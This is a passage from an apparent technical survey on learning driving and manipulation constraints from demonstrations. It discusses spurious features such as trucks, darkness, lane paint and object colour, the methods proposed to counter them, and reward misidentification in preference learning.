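Trucks could distort the learned gap considerably. Krajewski and colleagues found that average speeds in highD cluster around 80 km/h, typical of trucks, and 120 km/h, typical of cars. If the 100 demonstrations contain the usual share of trucks, the gap learned at 80 km/h is largely the one truck drivers keep, and a car that slowed to this speed would have to keep it too. Vehicle length adds to the problem because the distance between the centres of two 16 m trucks is 16 m longer than the free road between them. At 80 km/h, this difference is 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for two cars. Drivers who leave the same free space can therefore appear to obey different constraints if the gap is measured between centres.

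Crowding is a confounder because it influences both speed and gap. As a road fills up, drivers slow down and the distances between them shrink. Speed and gap would rise and fall together even if no driver deliberately matched one to the other. The data contain little very slow traffic, which could help distinguish the effect of crowding from deliberate matching. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which extracts test scenarios for automated lane keeping from highD, notes that the recordings mostly show higher speeds and that traffic-jam data would have suited its purpose better. A gap learned at 20 m/s from trucks on a flowing motorway may be a poor guide for cars in a queue.

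Liu and colleagues write that the German highways in highD have no speed limit, but the dataset has a speed-limit entry for each lane, which suggests that some stretches had one. Drivers may avoid 150 km/h because it is illegal on a restricted stretch, or because of fuel costs, a weak engine or the traffic ahead on an unrestricted one. If data from both kinds of road were pooled, some drivers would exceed 150 km/h, and a learner without access to the limits would probably infer a compromise that is too high for restricted roads and too low for unrestricted ones. Using recordings from a single scenario avoids this mixture, but the learner may then treat a local limit as a general rule.

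The benchmark's 76 features can separate more of these explanations. Distances to several neighbouring vehicles show how crowded the road is, at least nearby. The features would have to include vehicle class or size to separate trucks from cars, and the speed limit to separate the two kinds of road.

More features also give the learner more chances to choose the wrong one. In the benchmark's distance task, a fast agent would often come too close behind slow trucks, so "never follow a truck" would explain part of the difference between the agent and the demonstrator. The demonstrations would count against that rule if the expert sometimes followed a truck at 30 m, but not if the expert always overtook trucks.

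### Later work on driving constraints

Shah and colleagues, whose 2026 gridworld results appeared earlier, begin with the example of drivers who range from aggressive to cautious but share the same speed limits and lane boundaries. On a motorway, separating preferences from shared constraints could let a learner treat one driver's habit of staying four seconds behind the car ahead as a preference. It would not help with long gaps that other vehicles fill, because those gaps would be rare for every type of driver, and the learner could still mistake their rarity for a shared constraint.

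*DRIVE* (2025) learns graded constraints from demonstrations and tests them on inD, a set of drone recordings from German intersections. Its maps compare the learned constraint with the true one at several stages of training. The learned forbidden zones are scattered at first, begin to line up with real obstacles by epoch 6 and match them closely by epoch 24. These maps are more informative than a violation rate because they would show any harmless area marked as forbidden. The same comparison can't be made for gap constraints, because the positions of obstacles are known but nobody knows the true minimum gap for a hundred German drivers.

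Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reuse the two highD tasks and their imposed limits. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 70%, and their method searches for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. At 70%, its policies broke the true speed and distance constraints less often and earned more reward than policies from four earlier methods.

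The higher reward makes it unlikely that the method was simply stricter about everything on the motorway. Strictness did lower the violation rate in another experiment, with a simulated walking robot, where both violations and reward fell as Subramanian and colleagues raised the confidence level from 30% to 90%. For a minimum gap, "at least as strict" means that the learned distance must be no shorter than the true one, although their own driving example reverses the inequality, apparently by mistake. A constraint that requires a four-second gap where two seconds are enough meets this condition, and so does one that also forbids staying 200 m behind.

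## Lighting and lane markings in camera-based driving

The motorway learners received between 2 and 76 numbers at each time step. A small colour image of 160 by 128 pixels contains 61,440 numbers, which a network can combine into many features, such as average brightness, shadow length, road colour, road markings and nearby shopfronts. All of these vary with place and time of day, as does how cautiously people drive.

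Some features will match that caution by chance. Suppose drivers are cautious at half the places in a set of recordings, and a network can detect 1,000 scene features, each present at any given place with probability one half. With 10 places, about one feature (1,000/2¹⁰) will be present exactly where the drivers are cautious. With 20 places, the expected number is about 0.001. This number depends on how many places are recorded, not how many frames, so an hour of video from the same ten places is little better than a minute. Real scene features also aren't independent. Dusk brings darkness, headlights, lit windows and emptier pavements together, so one unlucky filming schedule can make many features misleading.

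### A junction at dusk

In this invented example, a team films drivers on an open road at noon and at a junction at dusk. The drivers go 50 km/h on the open road and 20 km/h at the junction, where cars may pull out from the side. A constraint learner receives the camera image and the speed. Its nominal reward favors progress, so its first policy drives at 50 km/h everywhere.

The recordings contain 800 frames of open road at noon and 200 frames at dusk, 160 of the junction and 40 of the open road just before it. For simplicity, the policy produces the same number of frames in each place. As in the brake-light example, the cost is one minus the drivers' share of the frames.

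| Situation | Drivers' frames | First policy's frames | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h at the junction | 0 | 160 | 1 |
| 50 km/h in the dark | 40 | 200 | 0.83 |
| 50 km/h in daylight | 800 | 800 | 0.5 |

The junction separates the two sets slightly better, but darkness is much easier to compute. Darkness is roughly an average over all the pixels, whereas a junction fills a small part of the image and its appearance changes with distance. A network may therefore learn darkness first. The next policy would drive at 20 km/h in every dark frame, including the 40 before the junction, where the drivers were still driving at 50. Those frames are evidence against darkness in the following round.

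If the team's clips begin at the junction, they contain no such frames. Both explanations then have a cost of 1, and training can end with either. Practice doesn't help, because the policy can't change the time of day. A car that has learned to avoid speed in the dark will drive very slowly on open roads at night and cross junctions at 50 km/h at noon.

The team could randomly brighten and darken the training images so that the network can't rely on brightness, but the network could then never learn to slow down for darkness, which is sometimes a real hazard. For example, on an unlit road with headlights that reach 60 m, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time from 80 km/h (58 m) but not from 90 km/h (70 m).

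### Swapping day and night

In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a correlation between light and traffic no longer holds. Their agents learned from rewards rather than inferring constraints, and received 12 to 24 numbers describing the scene instead of camera images. Four of the tasks take place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and each has a correlation in training that changes in the test.

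| Task | Training | Test | Standard agent's test reward | Test reward with Ding and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | The reverse | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | The other car accelerates | The other car slows down to block the agent | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross on green | Pedestrians cross on red | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| CarType | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | Fast trucks, slow motorcycles | 0.63 | 1.03 |

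A reward of 1 equals the standard agent's reward under training conditions. In the Brightness task, each test scene differs from a training scene only in its lighting, for example heavy traffic in the evening instead of by day. The agent lost 44% of its reward in this task, and if the simulator changed nothing else, the loss occurred because the agent responded to brightness. The drop in the Behavior task is larger but is weaker evidence about the effect of incidental features, since the other car drives differently and the agent needs a different response.

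Six other methods scored between 0.47 and 0.55 on Brightness, no better than the standard agent. Three of them prepare an agent for small disturbances to its inputs, and the change from day to night is larger than that.

Ding and colleagues' method alters the training data by replacing one number in a recorded state with the value from another state, chosen to differ strongly in that number and little in the rest. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward. Replacing the brightness value produces busy evenings, which are missing from the original data. The replacement can also break a real causal link, as they acknowledge. One example is the link between darkness and danger on an unlit road.

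They also tried penalising the weights on the agent's inputs to make it rely on fewer of them. This made the standard agent more robust when the misleading feature was irrelevant to the task, but not when both correlated features mattered. It might not help in the dusk example. In traffic, an agent needs to know where the other cars are but can do without brightness. At the junction, however, darkness alone explains why the drivers slowed down, so a network with few inputs could keep darkness and drop the junction.

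These results also make learned constraints harder to test. A policy trained under a correct constraint can still come to depend on brightness, so a car that drives badly at night has not necessarily learned a spurious constraint.

### Where the driver looks

Drivers tend to look at what matters for their next action, and eye trackers can record where they look. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) uses such recordings to train cloned policies. For each frame, it builds a mask with a bright spot where the person was looking and fainter, wider spots where they looked shortly before and after. A separate map shows which parts of the image most strongly activate the network's last image-processing layer. The training loss is the error in the predicted actions plus a weight λ times the squared difference between the map and the mask. Once trained, the policy needs no gaze data.

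They compared this with a method that needs no eye tracker. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, first train a network to assign one of 512 codes to each patch of an image, and similar objects tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, each code has a 50% chance of being dropped, and all its patches disappear together. The policy therefore can't rely on a single object, such as the score display in the game Pong. On 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen, this raised the average score from 73.2% of a human player's to 105.6%. (Both figures are measured from the score of random play.)

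Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran both methods on 15 Atari games, with and without the previous action on screen. The table gives the average improvement over plain cloning under the same conditions.

| Method | Without the symbol | With the symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Object masking | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Both | 21.9% | 29.3% |

The two methods do equally well on the ordinary games, and gaze is ahead only when a misleading symbol is on screen. This is good evidence that gaze reduces causal confusion rather than just improving training in general. But it only partly offsets the symbol's effect. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained policy scored lower with the symbol than plain cloning did without it.

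The driving test used 200 demonstrations in CARLA on ten tasks that seemed especially likely to cause causal confusion. Gaze improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and by 8.5% on new routes with different combinations of weather and light. If gaze gave special protection against changes in lighting, the gain should have been clearly larger on the new routes. The test excluded object masking because it trains slowly, so gaze and object masking are compared only on Atari.

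Neither method seems well suited to the dusk example. A gaze mask records where the driver looked but not which property of that place mattered, and at dusk the junction the driver looks at is itself dark. Dropping half of the objects from a dark image leaves the other half just as dark. Both methods should work better on road paint, which occupies a definite part of the image.

The gaze penalty could in principle also apply to a constraint network. Such a network trains on frames from both the drivers and its own policy, but only the drivers' frames have gaze data, so the penalty would apply only to those. That may be enough, since the cloned policies in two Atari games still did reasonably well with only 20% of the gaze data.

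### Cost maps learned from driving

Cost maps are the closest thing to constraints that researchers have learned from images of real driving. A cost map divides the ground around a vehicle into cells and gives each cell a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. A planner then chooses a path that combines low cost with progress towards the goal. Most of the maps below come from inverse reinforcement learning, so they are learned rewards with the sign reversed rather than constraints.

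In *CRESTE*, Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) trained a small wheeled robot on three hours of demonstrations in parks, town centres and residential streets. The robot normally uses a camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. With only one camera, it needed 1.38 human interventions per 100 m, compared with 0.76 for the full system. They attribute the difference to severe lighting effects such as lens flare, which spoil the cost map. The spread over five runs was large (0.90 and 0.48), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

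On a longer route, an earlier method that combines learned terrain costs with obstacle avoidance needed 48 interventions in 1.3 km, while their method needed one in 1.9 km. They attribute most of the earlier method's failures to neglected geometry, such as gaps at kerbs, or to poor cost maps in light and weather unlike those in training, but they don't give separate counts for the two causes.

These failures are due to lighting, but they are probably not spurious constraints. A network can produce poor costs in unfamiliar light without having learned to avoid darkness. Showing that it had learned to avoid darkness would require evidence that the demonstrators avoided dark places in the training data.

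This robot's planner also limits the harm that overall brightness can do. It compares 31 curved paths by summing discounted costs at 30 points along each. If darkness raised the cost of every cell equally, every path's total would rise by the same amount and the robot would still choose the same path. Overall brightness is therefore more likely to distort a constraint on speed, as at the junction, than a choice between paths. Path choice is vulnerable to features that vary between cells, such as shadows, surface colour and lane paint.

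Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues also asked people to correct the cost map. Where the learned path departed from the demonstrated one, the system generated alternative paths, and a person marked those that a robot shouldn't take. Retraining with these marks reduced interventions by about 70%, although the network's visual features stayed the same. Such marks could correct a wrong cost on lane paint if some alternatives cross the paint safely and the person leaves them unmarked. They couldn't separate the effect of darkness from that of the junction, because all the alternatives for a frame have the same light.

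Other researchers avoid the lighting problem by learning costs without camera images. *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning* (2019) describes a vehicle that learns costs from lidar maps and carries a camera only for visualisation. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023), Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues gave their network 12 features for each half-metre cell, such as height, slope and roughness. Darkness can't affect the costs such a network learns, but the network also can't learn a rule about lane markings, since paint is flat. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) describes a method that learns costs from categories of object and terrain instead of raw pixels. These costs can't depend directly on brightness,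 though the categories may be less reliable in poor light.

Triest and colleagues warn that large networks can make confident but wrong predictions about terrain that demonstrators rarely visited. They therefore train 16 networks and can plan with the average of the highest penalties predicted for each map cell. In the dusk example, suppose 12 networks had learned to penalize fast driving in darkness and 4 had learned to penalize it at the junction. At noon, the 12 might give fast driving at the junction a penalty of 0.1 and the 4 a penalty of 0.9. The overall average is 0.3, but the average of the highest quarter is 0.9, so a planner using the highest quarter would slow down. If all 16 had learned to penalize fast driving in darkness, which is likely if darkness is the easier feature to learn, both averages would be 0.1.

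Lee, Vlahov and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing lane paint in *Approximate Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Vision-based Imitation Learning*. They trained a network to imitate an automatic controller that drove a one-fifth-scale vehicle around a dirt track edged with black plastic tubes. They then treated every part of the image that activated one of the network's middle layers as a place to avoid. To test this method, they marked a zigzag lane on tarmac with white tape and ran the vehicle in the late afternoon. With this method, the vehicle kept to the lane most of the time. The original imitation network failed immediately, as did a method trained to reproduce ready-made cost maps, which produced a clear but wrong map of the new course.

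The surface, edge markings, lane width and light all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the failures. The success suggests that the middle layer responds to long edges in general, not only to black tubes. That was useful here, but a seam in the tarmac is also a long edge, so the vehicle might avoid it too.

### Isolating lane markings

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of lane markings on a constraint learner. Recordings of real traffic are poorly suited to this because a line often marks a real traffic rule. A driver who never crosses a solid white line may be obeying the line or avoiding the ditch behind it, whereas in a simulator the researcher decides which of the two constrains the driver.

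For example, an expert could learn to stay 1 m away from any drop at the edge of the road and to ignore paint. Every drop on the training roads would have a white line beside it, and the roads would have no other lines. Cutting across the edge would have to save time, or the learner would infer no constraint. The learner would receive camera images, with light, surface and traffic held constant. After training, the researcher would render the same stretch of road in four versions and measure the learned penalty for driving over the edge in each.

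| Edge of the road | Cost if the learner has found the drop | Cost if it has found the line |
|---|---|---|
| Drop and line | High | High |
| Drop, no line | High | Low |
| Line, no drop | Low | High |
| Neither | Low | Low |

Reading the cost directly avoids attributing the policy's mistakes to the constraint. A low cost for an unmarked drop could also mean that the network can't recognise drops at all. To rule this out, a second learner would train on roads where lines and drops occur independently.

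The researcher could then repeat the experiment with a few exceptions in the training data. If 1% of lines have no drop and each of 100 demonstrations passes 10 lines, the data will include about 10 harmless lines, which the expert will cross whenever that saves time. The experiment would measure how many of these crossings a neural learner needs before it discards "avoid white lines".

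## Object colour and position in robot manipulation

Robot arms are convenient for testing what a learner does when two features that always occurred together in training no longer do, because a researcher can rearrange the objects on a table in seconds. The experiments below tested cloned policies and learned rewards, so any conclusion about learned constraints is an inference.

### A cup that always stands beside a bowl

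*CIVIL*, the 2025 paper on cloned policies, starts with the example of a person teaching a robot arm to fetch a cup for a coffee machine. A bowl stands next to the cup in every demonstration. The person reaches for the cup, but a policy that reaches for the spot beside the bowl would make the same movements.

In the paper's linear model, the policy multiplies each recorded input by a weight and adds the results to get an action. Let W be the correct weights. If some other set of weights V gives zero on every recorded step, then W + V fits the demonstrations exactly as well as W, so the recordings cannot determine which weights are correct.

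Causal confusion can arise with only two inputs. Let c and b be the positions of the cup and the bowl along the table in centimetres, each measured from its own average in the demonstrations. The bowl keeps a fixed distance from the cup in the demonstrations, so b always equals c. The correct action is to move the gripper to c, but a policy that moves it to w₁c + w₂b fits every demonstration perfectly as long as w₁ + w₂ = 1. If somebody then moves the cup to 10 and the bowl to −10, this policy moves the gripper to 10(w₁ − w₂), which is correct only if w₂ = 0.

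| Weight on cup | Weight on bowl | Error in the demonstrations | Gripper goes to | Distance from the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 cm |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 20 cm |

The pseudo-inverse, a standard formula for solving such equations, gives the smallest weights that fit, here 0.5 and 0.5. The robot can therefore miss the cup even though it uses the cup's position.

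The paper's claim that any non-zero correlation between inputs causes the problem is too strong. The weights are undetermined only if some inputs exactly determine another. Suppose the bowl stands d centimetres from its usual place beside the cup in one extra demonstration. If the demonstrator is perfectly precise, that demonstration forces the weight on the bowl to zero. If the demonstrator misses the cup by 1 cm, the estimated weight is wrong by 1/d, which is 0.5 when the bowl has moved 2 cm and 0.05 when it has moved 20 cm. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so it would take about 100 demonstrations with the bowl moved 2 cm to match one with it moved 20 cm.

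### Marking the relevant objects

In the CIVIL method, the teacher indicates which objects matter. Before demonstrating, the teacher sticks small printed markers on them that a camera can track. The teacher can also talk while demonstrating, for example by saying "pick up the cup". A vision model finds the marked or named objects in each image, and the software blacks out everything else. The policy then learns from these images, and some of its internal features have to reproduce the marker positions.

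After training, the robot has no markers or speech to rely on, so a second network learns to extract the same features from complete images. These images include the bowl again, and if it always stands beside the cup, nothing in the training objective prevents the network from using the bowl to locate the cup. The method can also use extra images in which someone has rearranged and marked the objects without giving a demonstration. These would remove the correlation between the two positions, and they take less work than new demonstrations.

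The researchers tested the method on a real arm in four tasks, each with misleading companions in training.

| Task | What accompanied the target in training |
|---|---|
| Stir vegetables or scoop meat | A tomato can with the vegetables, a sauce bottle with the meat |
| Press a red button | A yellow cup behind the button |
| Pick up a cup | A bowl in front of the cup |
| Pull a bowl to the centre | A plastic eggplant in the bowl and a carrot in front of it |

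An expert gave 20 demonstrations of each task except the button task, which had 10. In the tests, the companions moved at random, and in every task except cooking the target could also be in a new position. CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than two other methods in all four tasks. One of the other methods also received the teacher's choice of objects but succeeded less than 15% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the method having to find the objects while the robot was moving, which it often failed to do once the gripper touched them. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about causal confusion. Neither of the other methods was plain behavioural cloning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the companions would have misled an ordinary policy.

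A user study did include plain cloning. Ten participants, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, taught the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach with markers and speech and five minutes to teach without them. They averaged about 9 demonstrations with them and 11 without. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained each method on about seven minutes of teaching. The policy trained with markers and speech succeeded in more than 77% of trials, compared with about 40% for plain cloning.

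This result is good evidence that a few minutes are better spent on explanation than on two more demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about spurious correlations, because the other objects on the table were placed randomly during training. The cup always started in the same position, yet plain behaviour cloning failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for CIVIL, so the markers may have helped mainly with precision.

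In simulation, CIVIL almost always picked up a red block from the middle of the table after 120 demonstrations that had started only at the sides. The other methods did so less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on extra images of randomly placed blocks with their positions recorded, and some of those blocks were probably in the middle.

Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, try to avoid human labels by learning a mask that suppresses some of a cloned policy's inputs. The method relies on irrelevant inputs varying in the demonstrations without changing the expert's action. The abstract reports an improvement of at least 30% over other methods in changed environments, while the introduction reports a success rate about 9% higher. Neither figure applies to a cup that always appears with its bowl. In the two-input example, c and b are equal in every demonstration,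 so training adjusts both weights equally and nothing causes it to suppress the bowl.

### Learned rewards that pass the test and fail the task

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of recorded runs. The runs came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action. A program used the true reward to label the better run in each pair, so the labels contained no human error. After training on 52,326 comparisons, the reward network ranked new pairs from the same source almost perfectly. The researchers then trained a reinforcement learning agent on the learned reward.

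| Task | New comparisons ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one (277 against 124 in feeding, for example), so the agents were not simply bad at maximising it.

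In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed correlated slightly with reward in the recordings, and the agent turned this small bonus into a large one by spinning much faster than in any recording. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the signed difference between spoon and mouth positions fitted the comparisons about as well as the actual distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the learned reward was highest behind the patient's head.

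Tien and colleagues greatly improved performance on the reaching task by removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these inputs they left in. Removing them didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant and the network had used it in the wrong form. A teacher who correctly marked the spoon and the mouth as relevant would not have prevented this error.

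Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in reaching and from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. Taking the runs from partly trained policies instead of a perturbed expert gave similar or worse results. Performance stayed poor even after 50 rounds of comparing runs from the newest policy and retraining. Random labelling errors in fewer than 3% of comparisons lowered performance considerably, although accuracy on new pairs stayed high. In one version of the feeding task, hiding the information about the food cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%. The arm still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way.

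Larger networks brought a steady improvement only in feeding, and only with the largest dataset. Tien and colleagues also compared the rewards learned by a small and a large network with the true reward, using a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent. The large network was closer to the true reward on states like those in the recordings (0.210 compared with 0.233), but further from it on the states its policy went on to visit (0.707 compared with 0.598).

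### A blue sponge and a clear glass

To apply these findings to a constraint, suppose a person guides an arm across a crowded worktop. The nominal reward favours short paths. The person steers around the fragile objects, which are all blue china, but lets the arm brush against wooden spoons and cardboard boxes, none of them blue. The learner computes the cost of touching an object as one weight times "fragile" plus another times "blue". As with the cup and the bowl, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the demonstrations.

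| Object | Correct cost | Cost with all weight on "blue" | Cost with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue china cup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden spoon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue sponge | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clear glass | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With all the weight on "blue", the arm avoids the sponge, so it can't wipe the table with that sponge if that is its task. It also hits a clear glass standing on the shortest path. With equal weights, the result depends on the planner's cost threshold. If the planner forbids any cost above 0.3, the arm avoids both objects, and if it forbids only costs above 0.7, the arm hits the glass.

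A network that learns from camera images would probably rely on colour, which, like darkness at the junction, is easier to detect than the real hazard. As with the frosted windscreens, more recordings from the same worktop would not reveal the error. The policy would also tend to exploit the gap in the constraint. Tien and colleagues' agents went to states where the learned reward was too high. Similarly, an agent under a learned constraint goes where the nominal reward is high and the constraint is too weak, such as along a short path through a clear glass. The arm would hit the glass whenever doing so saved time.

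Markers would not solve this problem because, like gaze, they pick out the cup but not the property that matters. The demonstrator has to name that property or include an object that shares only the cup's colour or only its position.

### Giving reasons in words

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested whether a stated reason can separate size from colour in a learned reward. A simulated arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for placing and pushing, and each comparison came with the reason "the cube is larger". The test swapped the colours.

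The method uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector, then splits the network's representation of each run into a part along that vector and a remainder. Training requires the first part to account for which run is better. The more successful of two versions also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both runs' rewards. The table gives the share of colour-swapped pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly from camera images, where guessing would score 50%.

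| Task | Trained alone, no reasons | Four tasks together, no reasons | Four tasks together, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

A score of 5.3% means that colour determined the reward's choice almost every time. Pooling the four tasks helped considerably even without reasons, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two.

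The reasons probably also depend on that variety. The language model supplies a vector for "larger", but the network that looks at the cubes has to learn what the vector refers to. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, it could link the vector to redness and still satisfy every term in the training objective. Only a property shared by all the tasks fits the same reason in each of them. On the worktop, a demonstrator who explained every detour with "it could break" might likewise teach the network to associate "could break" with the colour blue.

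The benefit was less consistent when the network received numerical descriptions instead of images. In pulling, the version with reasons scored 86.0%, below the 90.7% for pooled training without them. In a two-task version of the numerical test, giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons worked nearly as well as giving them for all. Accuracy on colour-swapped picking was 78.3% with a quarter and 82.0% with all, compared with 54.0% for a network trained on that task alone without reasons. All of these experiments used simulations and reasons written by a program, and Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues note that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

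*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses language and demonstrations to learn a reward rather than a constraint, even when the task is to avoid something. An arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and the demonstrator says, for example, "Stay away from the laptop". The state consists of 19 named numbers, such as the laptop's coordinates. A language model uses the instruction to mark each number as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the method adds random noise to the irrelevant numbers and penalises the network if the reward changes.

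In simulation, a method that used the instruction only as a network input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the new method. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the new method reduced regret by 44.8% compared with that method. Regret is the true reward lost by choosing the trajectory with the highest learned reward. When all the relevance marks were correct, the reduction was 59.4%.

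Instructions are often vague, so the method can also use a language model to infer what the person meant. The model receives the demonstration, the shortest path between the same two points and a remark such as "Stay away". Comparing the demonstration with the shortest path is close to the inference rule of constraint learning. On average, the model's answers included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

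Clarification made the relevance marks more selective. With vague instructions, 47% of the numbers marked relevant were irrelevant, and after clarification this fell to about 30%. But the share of relevant numbers that the model missed rose slightly, from 9% to 12%. For a constraint, missing a relevant number is usually worse than marking an irrelevant one, because the input that the learner ignores may be the one that reveals the hazard.

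Deleting the inputs marked irrelevant worked well when the marks were correct and poorly when they came from the language model. The noise penalty tolerated wrong marks better, because the demonstrations could still make the reward depend on an input that the model had wrongly marked irrelevant. In the worktop example, the demonstrations would not correct such an error. If the language model marked colour relevant and material irrelevant, "avoid blue" would fit every demonstration and incur no penalty.

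## States avoided because of the demonstrator's task or dynamics

The colour of a cup and the light at a junction are properties of the scene, but demonstrators also stay out of states because their task didn't take them there or because their vehicle couldn't have handled them. A learner that attributes these absences to the scene will apply them as constraints to robots with different tasks and dynamics. Most of the evidence below concerns learned constraints.

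### What a single task leaves unvisited

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* gives the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whatever its task. Suppose a person demonstrates only how to make toast. She walks between the bread bin, the toaster and the table, going around a wet patch of floor because it is a hazard. She also never visits the sink, but only because she has nothing to do there.

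The inference rule alone would not forbid the sink, since a detour there would have earned no extra reward. The problem comes from the way many learners train. The paper treats the alternation between policy and constraint as a game. The policy player looks for behaviour that earns a high reward at a low cost. The constraint player looks for a cost that makes this behaviour score as far below the expert's as possible. The game is

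max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

where J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, π_E is the expert's policy, r is the nominal reward and λ is the weight on the cost c.

A policy that only maximised reward would never go to the sink, so the constraint player would gain nothing by forbidding it. But engineers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting partly at random. The policy then visits every reachable state with some probability, and the constraint player gains by forbidding every state the expert did not visit.

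When the expert never visits a state, the penalty doesn't reflect how tempting that state was. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows that the best classifier for distinguishing policy states from expert states gives each state a cost equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's visit frequency to the expert's. If the policy spends 30% of its time on the wet patch and 0.1% at the sink, and the expert spends none at either, both costs are infinite. Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold would reject a constraint that removes only 0.1% of trajectories. A neural classifier has no such threshold, so a robot could learn to avoid the sink as well as the wet patch, which would leave it able to make toast but unable to wash up.

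The cautious approach described earlier deliberately forbids everything unseen. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* tests it in gridworlds where the goals change after learning. Its policies stayed safe, while those from methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did not. The approach would also keep the washing-up robot safe, but only by keeping it away from the sink.

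### Demonstrations of several tasks

The multi-task version of the game sums the same expression over all the tasks, with a separate policy for each task and one shared constraint. If the person also demonstrates washing up, forbidding the sink penalises the expert in that task, so the constraint player gains much less by forbidding it.

The paper tests this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot can walk through the walls, but each step inside one has a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks has a different goal on the right-hand side. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. A network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls, and policies trained under its constraint matched the expert's reward and violations after one round.

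Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs by average or maximum failed, probably because each network marks as walls the corridors its own expert never used. If experts enter a corridor in only two of the ten tasks, the other eight networks may mark it as a wall, giving an average of 0.8, which is above the map's threshold of 0.5. The pooled network can learn that the corridor is open because its training data includes the demonstrations that pass through it.

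Ten tasks were enough for an approximate map, but recovering the constraint exactly takes far more. The paper's condition for identifying the constraint uniquely requires as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 648 for Scobee and Sastry's 9-by-9 grid with eight moves. Each policy must be optimal, none may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must reduce the reward each expert can earn.

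The paper calls this condition strong and also proves a weaker guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the number of tasks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints, and the learned constraint limits violations on average over new tasks from the same distribution. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks from a different distribution, such as oven repairs for a robot trained on breakfast tasks.

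Adding more tasks also corrects only for correlations that change between tasks. If the wet patch always lies on blue tiles, the toast and washing-up tasks will both support "avoid blue". The paper's single-task experiments recovered a speed limit and a position limit almost exactly, but they restricted the constraint to a linear function of speed alone or position alone, so the learner could not have chosen any other feature.

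### When a crash can no longer be avoided

The backward reachable tube of a set of failures contains the failures themselves and every state from which the vehicle will fail whatever it does. The formal definition also allows for the worst possible disturbance, such as wind. The 2025 paper on these tubes shows that constraint learners recover this whole set, not just the failures. The proof works because a driver who avoids only trees will drive identically to one who also avoids every state in which hitting a tree has become unavoidable, so no recording can show which constraint the driver had in mind.

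The tube depends on the vehicle. A car with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, ignoring reaction time. If a wall blocks a straight road, the tube contains every state in which the wall is nearer than that.

| Speed | Stopping distance with strong brakes (8 m/s²) | Stopping distance with weak brakes (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6 m | 13 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m | 50 m |
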